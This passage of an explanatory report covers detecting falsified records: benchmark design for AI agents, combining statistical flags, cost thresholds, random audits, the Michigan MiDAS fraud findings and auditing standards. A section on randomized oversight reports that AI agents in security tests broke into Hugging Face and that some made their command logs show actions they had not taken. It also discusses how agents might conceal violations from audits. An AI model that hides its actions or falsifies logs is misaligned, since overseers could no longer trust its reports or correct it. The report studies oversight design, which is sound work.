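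A coherent falsification should put the false event in every record that the falsifier controls, as the wholesaler's fictitious sale does. The true figure should remain in at least some independent sources, such as a bank's own record. Where no independent source has it, the right response is to say that the figure cannot be verified.

The prompt should not mention errors or fraud. A second set of runs on the same files, with an explicit instruction to check them, would show how much recall the agent loses without that instruction.

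The agent should be able to run code, search for other sources and request a confirmation. Each check should take some time or money, as real checks do. The agent should receive the records through the same tools it would use at work.

Tests should use a realistic base rate of false files, because an agent that distrusts every file looks good when half of them are false. At a base rate of 5%, a test with 2,000 files would contain 100 false ones, enough to measure a recall of 80% to within about eight percentage points. The many clean files matter just as much, because they are needed to measure the false positive rate. If an agent flags none of n clean files, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Establishing a rate below 1% therefore takes roughly 300 clean files with no flags, and Panda had 43 clean files.

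The researchers would also have to score the five steps separately and read the agent's reasons. Scoring only the verdict would give credit to a model that flags the right company for the wrong reason, as GPT-5.5 did with Premier Financial Bancorp.

No published test appears to have all five features. The table compares the four that come closest to parts of the design.

| Test | Matched clean records | Coherent falsification | No hint | Tools allowed | Realistic base rate |
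|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Liu and colleagues | No | Yes, from real cases | No | No | No |
| Han and colleagues | No falsified records | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |

Yang and colleagues came closest to testing whether agents question the records they are given. They compared true and false versions of the same results, gave no hint in the basic prompt and let the agents keep using their tools. But every run in the false condition included the false results, so agents had no realistic mix of true and false results to judge against, and calling the code tool again could only return more altered numbers. The questions covered general knowledge, published documents and arithmetic, so the study doesn't show what share of falsified clinic returns or company ledgers agents would detect.

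## Combining flags, random checks and the decision to act

An agent that tests a suspicious return still has to decide what to do if the test flags it. In the example of the 200 clinics, ten of which falsified their reports, the test flagged eight falsifiers and 19 honest clinics, so about 30% of its flags were correct. A second test can strengthen the evidence if it does not make the same mistakes.

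### Adding a second test

Suppose the original test compares each clinic's births with the population of its area, and the ministry adds a test that compares births with the number of babies who later received a first vaccine there. This vaccination test has 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate. Assume for now that the two tests are independent among honest clinics and among falsifiers, so that within each group, clinics that fail one test are no more likely than others to fail the other.

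On average, the vaccination test will flag 5.6 of the eight falsifiers and 1.9 of the 19 honest clinics that the population test flagged. Precision among clinics that fail both tests is therefore 5.6 out of 7.5, or 75%.

| Result | Falsifiers | Honest clinics | Chance that the clinic is falsifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails both tests | 5.6 | 1.9 | 75% |
| Fails only the population test | 2.4 | 17.1 | 12% |
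| Fails only the vaccination test | 1.4 | 17.1 | 8% |
| Passes both tests | 0.6 | 153.9 | 0.4% |

Likelihood ratios give the same answer with less work. A test's likelihood ratio is its recall divided by its false positive rate, which is 8 for the population test and 7 for the vaccination test. Each flag multiplies the odds of falsification by that ratio. Before any test, the odds are 10 to 190, so after two flags they are

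odds = 8 × 7 × 10/190 ≈ 2.95

and the probability is 2.95/3.95, or 75%. Passing a test lowers the odds in the same way. The multiplier is then the share of falsifiers that pass divided by the share of honest clinics that pass, which for the vaccination test is 0.3/0.9, or one third.

Requiring two flags raises precision but lowers recall. A ministry that looked only at clinics with two flags would miss 4.4 of the ten falsifiers. If it looked at every clinic with at least one flag, it would miss only 0.6 but would also suspect 36 honest clinics.

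### Tests that make the same mistake

Women may travel from other areas to a clinic with a good midwife and then take their babies home for vaccination. The clinic will report far more births than its local population or vaccination numbers would predict, so it will fail both tests even though its report is true.

If the vaccination test flags half of the 19 honest clinics that the population test flagged, instead of a tenth, 9.5 honest clinics will have two flags. Precision is then 5.6 out of 15.1, or 37%, only slightly better than with the population test alone. The second flag multiplies the odds by only 1.4 (0.7/0.5). An agent that treated the flags as independent, multiplying the odds by 8 and then by 7, would report a probability of 75%, twice the correct figure.

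The two tests can also catch many of the same falsifiers, because careless ones tend to fail every test and test-aware ones tend to pass. If all seven falsifiers that the vaccination test catches are among the eight that the population test catches, two falsifiers pass both. A clinic that passes both tests then has a 1.3% chance of being a falsifier instead of 0.4%.

A ministry can measure the first kind of overlap if it has a set of clinics with verified reports. If the tests were independent, about 1% of honest clinics would fail both, but 5% do in the example with the popular clinics.

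Asking several LLMs has the same problem. The four that judged AI-made photographs for Tan and colleagues often missed the same fakes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) analyses an agent that matches orders, invoices and goods receipts, and concludes that a second agent adds no independence if it uses the same family of models and the same data connections. A model from a different vendor, combined with fixed matching rules, does much better. The rules would always catch a duplicate invoice with altered payee details, and a planted instruction would have to work on two different models. This argument is based on how the systems are built rather than on an experiment, but the photograph results support it.

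### When a flag is strong enough

How high the probability has to be before the ministry acts depends on the cost of the two possible mistakes. Let A be the cost of accusing an honest clinic, M the cost of missing a falsified report, and p the probability that the report is false. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is cheaper when

p > A / (A + M)

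Suppose a falsified report costs the ministry $50,000 in undeserved funding, and wrongly cutting an honest clinic's funding does $250,000 of harm to the clinic and its patients. The threshold is 250/300, or 83%, so the ministry should not cut funding even for clinics that fail both tests. If the harm were $100,000, the threshold would be 67%, and the ministry should cut their funding. Nobody knows the harm precisely, so a ministry should be wary of acting when a plausible change in the estimate would reverse the decision.

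A visit needs much weaker evidence because it does little harm to an honest clinic. If it costs $2,000 and reliably stops a false claim of $50,000, it pays for itself when p is above 4% (2,000/50,000). Every clinic with at least one flag is above this threshold, and clinics that pass both tests are far below it. The ministry would visit about 45 clinics for $91,000 and could expect to find nine of the ten falsifiers.

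*Priced, not passed* (2026) applies this kind of accounting to AI agents that look for defects in Brazilian digital tax records, comparing the monetary cost of their mistakes with that of a set of fixed rules. When the assumed chance of a tax penalty was 5%, two LLM agents each cost over 5,000 reais more per case than the rules. At 40%, one of them, hydrogen, cost about 3,300 reais less, though the difference could be due to chance. Which method was cheaper therefore depended partly on the assumed level of enforcement.

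Hydrogen's false alarms cost nothing in 90 cases. Its larger losses, about 7,100 reais per case, came from defects that the rules would have caught. The agents could run the rules themselves, but in around 40% of cases they used all 60 permitted tool calls without reporting anything. Having the software run the rules every time would make more sense than leaving the choice to the agent.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

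The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency acted on automated flags with far too little evidence. Its computer system, MiDAS, flagged suspected benefit fraud and in many cases also made the finding that led to a penalty. The agency stopped these automatic decisions in August 2015, and a court settlement made the change binding in 2017, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

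The agency then reviewed all the fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015 in which people were penalized and did not appeal. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the results.

| How the agency first decided the case | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
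| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% |

The agency refunded more than $20.8 million. FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reported that an earlier partial review had overturned 93% of 22,427 cases.

If the review was right, about 15% of the computer's fraud findings were correct. Accusing people on that evidence makes sense only if missing a fraud is at least 5.7 times as bad as accusing an innocent person. That ratio is hard to justify when the innocent person has lost their job and faces a fraud penalty.

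Most of the people whose fraud findings the agency reversed had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. In other cases, an employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later found that the person had not earned them in the weeks when they claimed benefits. The computer had detected real discrepancies but wrongly treated them as fraud. A ministry would make the same mistake if it treated a surplus of births as proof of falsification.

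Findings that involved an investigator were more accurate, perhaps only because those cases were stronger, but 44% were still wrong. A person who sees only the computer's evidence may have little reason to reject its finding.

Investigators also have limited time. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, model a regulator that uses AI to detect violations and conclude that a partial investment can cause congestion instead of deterrence. When there are too few people to review the flags, the false positive rate matters as much as the detection rate. In the clinic example, a ministry with time for ten visits would find about three falsifiers if it chose at random from the 27 clinics that fail the population test. It would find about six if it started with the clinics that fail both tests.

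### Checking at random

Flags direct visits to the clinics whose records look most suspicious, but a falsifier who knows the tests will avoid looking suspicious. Random checks do not depend on how the records look. The ministry draws some clinics by lot after they have submitted their returns and sends someone to verify each return, much as survey organisations call back some of the people their interviewers reported meeting.

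Suppose falsifying gains a clinic G if nobody checks, and being caught costs it P. If the ministry checks a share q of clinics and every check exposes a false report, the expected gain from falsifying is

(1 − q) × G − q × P

This is negative when

q > G / (G + P)

If G is $50,000 and P is $200,000, the threshold is 20%. A ministry that checked more than 40 of the 200 clinics would make falsification unprofitable on average, even for a clinic that can pass every statistical test.

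The penalty matters as much as the number of checks. If a clinic that is caught only has to return the money, P is zero and the ministry would have to check every clinic. A larger P allows fewer checks, but clinics can't pay unlimited fines, and a heavier penalty does more harm when a check wrongly condemns an honest clinic. Reducing G also allows fewer checks and avoids these problems. Rwanda's use of group medians, for example, limits what one health centre can gain. If the funding rule halved G, the threshold would fall from 20% to 11%.

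The formula assumes that people who falsify figures weigh the money at stake and know the chance of being caught. Some of the Ethiopian health workers falsified figures under pressure from managers, so refusing may have seemed more dangerous than being caught. In that case the penalty would have to fall on the managers to have much effect.

Random checks also provide information that flags can't. If 4 of 80 randomly chosen clinics falsified their returns, 5% is an unbiased but rough estimate of the base rate. The ministry can also check how many of those four its tests had flagged, which measures recall more fairly than using frauds that the same tests helped to find. It should therefore keep some random visits even if its flags are good.

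### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) field-tested random checks together with other reforms in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The average fee, about 24,000 rupees, was less than the cost of a proper audit at most factories, so auditors were probably inventing some of the readings.

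The experiment covered 473 factories around two cities over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half and changed four things for them:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew that this could happen.
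- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers' readings. It ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Near the end, engineers also secretly repeated readings at a sample of the other factories, where the old system continued. Auditors there had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, while the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

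Such false reports were about 80% less common at the factories in the reformed system. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution under the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest cut theirs the most.

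The reform did not end false reporting. In the reformed group, 39% of the auditors' particle readings were just under the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings. The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the random checks. They doubt that any one change would have worked as well alone. Without random assignment, for example, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would still attract more customers.

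The 20% rate matches the clinic example by coincidence, and the experiment does not test the formula. In the first year, the researchers announced no penalty for inaccurate readings, although auditors may have feared losing their licences. But the result is good evidence that people who falsify records respond when somebody independent may check their work. It also suggests that a ministry should not let a clinic, or the district office that benefits from its figures, choose and pay whoever verifies them.

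### When more checks lead to better hiding

Falsifiers can respond to checks by stopping or by hiding the falsification better. The economists Gans and Holden model this choice mathematically in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (2026). Their model covers AI agents that break rules, not people who give false records to AI systems. They wrote the paper after AI agents in OpenAI's security tests broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Some of those agents had developed ways to make a log of their commands show actions they had not taken.

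Applying the model to clinics is an analogy, but the mechanism does not require the offender to be software, and Gans and Holden write that it also applies to people. More audits deter some offenders, but those who continue have more reason to conceal their actions, so the chance of catching each of them can fall.

Suppose a ministry checks 10% of clinics and every check of a false report exposes it. A falsifier then has a 10% chance of being caught. If the ministry doubles the checks to 20%, some clinics stop falsifying, but the rest start to coach patients and prepare false registers. If a check now exposes only 40% of false reports, the remaining falsifiers have an 8% chance of being caught. The ministry will catch fewer clinics and may conclude that honesty has improved more than it has.

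Concealment changes the formula for random checks. If s is the chance that a check exposes a false report, the ministry needs

q × s > G / (G + P)

With the threshold still at 20%, if s is 30%, the ministry has to check two thirds of the clinics. If s is below 20%, checking all of them is not enough.

In the model, rare random audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it, the agent cannot learn whether an audit is coming, and the penalty can be large enough. When an agent can erase the evidence for less than it gains from the violation, no penalty or amount of auditing will deter every type. The remaining options are to reduce the gain or make concealment harder.

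A company that trains an AI agent can choose how heavily to penalise it, but a clinic's wealth limits the fine it can pay. Rare checks are therefore less likely to deter clinics, and the quality of the evidence from each check matters even more. A clinic can easily hide falsified records from an inspector who only reads its own register. Calling a random sample of the mothers listed there makes this harder, because the clinic would need people with working phone numbers to pose as them. The list of clinics to visit also has to stay secret from both the clinics and the district office.

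### What a system can do with a suspicion

An AI system that doubts a record has several options between accepting it and accusing somebody. For the clinic that reported 412 births when its population suggests about 210, they are:

| Response | In this case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Request the source | Ask for the delivery register, with names and dates | The clinic can write a false register |
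| Seek a second source | Call mothers, or count first vaccinations | It may not exist, or may differ for innocent reasons |
| Widen the uncertainty | Recommend a budget for 210 births and one for 412 | The ministry still has to choose |
| Refer the case to a person | Send the figures and test results to an inspector | The inspector may simply agree with the system |

An agent should collect whatever outside evidence it can before asking a clinic for its register, because the request warns the clinic that someone has doubts. The request is still worthwhile, because an honest clinic may have a simple explanation, such as the closure of a neighbouring maternity ward in March.

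Widening the uncertainty around a reported figure should not mean quietly replacing it with an average. If there is a 75% chance that the true number of births is 210 and a 25% chance that it is the reported 412, the expected number is about 260. Funding the clinic for 260 births would overpay a falsifier by 50 births and underpay an honest clinic by 152, and the clinic might never learn that anybody doubted its report. It would be fairer to pay for 210 now, tell the clinic why, and release the rest if a visit confirms the reported figure. This would still be hard on an honest clinic that is short of cash, so the visit has to happen soon.

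A useful referral includes the evidence on both sides, the false positive rate of each test and any checks the system could not make. It should call the record unverified, not fraudulent. An agent that can move money should be able to hold a disputed payment briefly, but a person should decide on any penalty, with evidence beyond what the agent's flag contained.

### What the auditing standard requires

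Auditors already have rules for this situation. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards many countries use, has revised its main standard on fraud. IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) applies to audits of financial periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. It is a useful comparison, although it binds auditors and not the software that a lender or ministry uses.

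The standard does not require auditors to test for forged documents, but they must investigate further if something they come across makes them believe that a record may not be authentic. The standard's examples include duplicated serial numbers, unexpected logos and an electronic file edited after it was supposedly final. An agent could check every document for such signs with little effort, so there is less reason to excuse it from searching. It would then need a way to deal with the false alarms.

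When a document is doubtful, the standard suggests that auditors question managers, confirm the facts directly with the third party, consult an expert or use software that checks authenticity. An AI system has similar options: it can request the source, seek a second one or involve a person. The standard also requires auditors to make some procedures unpredictable, for much the same reason that a ministry should choose clinics by lot. Auditors must not favour evidence that supports the managers' account over evidence that contradicts it.

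Auditors who suspect fraud must investigate, normally by questioning managers at an appropriate level, and consider whether they can still trust what the managers have told them. If they suspect the managers themselves, they must tell the people who oversee the company, such as its board. They must also determine whether the law requires them to inform an outside authority. A ministry could set a similar rule for an AI adviser, so that doubts about a district's figures go to someone outside that district.

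Auditors who can't get enough evidence to conclude whether fraud has seriously distorted the accounts have to consider what that means for their published opinion. They don't decide whether fraud has occurred in the legal sense, but they can't treat the accounts as sound just because nobody has proved otherwise. The AI agents that Yang and colleagues tested seldom did anything comparable when their tools gave them false information.
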